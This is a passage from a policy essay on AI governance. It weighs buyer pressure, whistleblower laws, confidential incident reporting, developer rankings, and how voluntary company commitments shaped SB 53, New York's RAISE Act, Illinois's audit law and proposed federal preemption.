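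Buyers can set their own conditions. A bank could refuse any model that independent evaluators had not examined, and a government that did the same would affect a large market without creating a regulator. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. But buyers may use such conditions to promote norms other than caution, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a powerful buyer can also push a supplier to drop a limit.

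Whistleblowers are most useful where the other pressures are weakest, because they can report what happens inside a company before it releases anything. California's law, SB 53, protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act doesn't, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, but this may matter little while most leading American developers are headquartered in California. SB 53 mainly protects reports to managers and public authorities, and an employee who goes to a newspaper has less certain protection, so the law is better at alerting the attorney general to a danger than at shaming the company.

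New York has made a similar choice about accidents. From January 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's public records law will not cover these reports. Companies may be more candid in private, as the utilities were with INPO, but confidential reports won't affect their reputations.

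### What country rankings suggest about grading developers

In 2015, the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons published research on whether governments respond to being graded. They examined the American government's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. Countries were more likely to criminalize trafficking once the report covered them, and also if it placed them on a watch list. A grade is easy to compare from year to year, and ministers, journalists and campaigners at home can all use it.

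The United States can withhold some aid from countries in the lowest tier, so fear of a penalty may explain part of this. Kelley and Simmons later worked with Rush Doshi to study the World Bank's ranking of countries by how easy it was to do business there. The bank did not punish countries for a low rank, yet governments changed their regulations to climb the list, partly because they thought investors were reading it. But governments could focus on just what the bank measured, and in 2021 the bank abandoned the ranking after investigators found irregularities in the data for several countries, including China.

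The Future of Life Institute's letter grades for AI developers have some of the same strengths, since they appear regularly and are easy to understand. But the institute cannot withhold aid. A ranking would probably have more influence if large customers or insurers used it, and if evaluators working inside the companies checked the answers it is based on.

### Do voluntary norms delay law or prepare it?

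Critics such as Floridi fear that voluntary norms take the place of laws, and President Trump's September accord gives that fear some support. Defenders reply that company promises helped to shape the laws. CSIS compared nine documents, including the Seoul promises and a proposal by Anthropic as well as six state laws and bills and the European Union's code of practice. It found four measures in all nine: a safety framework, an assessment of risks, steps to reduce them, and publication of the framework.

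CSIS thinks the companies' documents and the laws developed together, because the same few companies, academics and campaigners took part in both. For example, Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped to lead work on the European code. The overlap does not prove that the laws copied the companies' documents. Legislators were evidently not just copying from Anthropic, because protection of weights appears in every document except Anthropic's proposal.

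The American laws left out stricter rules that had been proposed in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that it also set fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation, which could have meant $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train. SB 53, which became law a year later, caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a developer may fear the embarrassment of a violation more than the fine.

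New York's law followed a similar path. The version legislators passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November the attorney general announced a unit dedicated to enforcing the amended law, which takes effect on 1 January.

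The European code is stricter on this point. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves. The code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

Voluntary norms seem to have made it easier to pass laws about documents and reporting, while the rule that would burden developers most has made much less progress. It is harder to show that the norms caused this. Industry opposed the stricter American proposals, and probably would have done so even if no company had made voluntary commitments. But familiar company practice gave governors an alternative that was easier to sign. CSIS suggests that SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved towards its narrower requirements. Companies have good reason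 to welcome laws that mainly require what they already do, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard.

Defenders of modest laws argue that they can be strengthened later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois has already gone further than California and New York. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act follows those states' model but adds compulsory independent audits, which both had dropped. This is some evidence that modest early laws do not permanently lock in weak requirements.

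Congress could strengthen or weaken oversight of AI developers. A House draft from June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators wanted to give developers a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. State laws lack that power to stop a release. But both drafts would override state laws, so if Congress kept that part and weakened the rest, the audits that Illinois now requires could end with nothing stricter to replace them.
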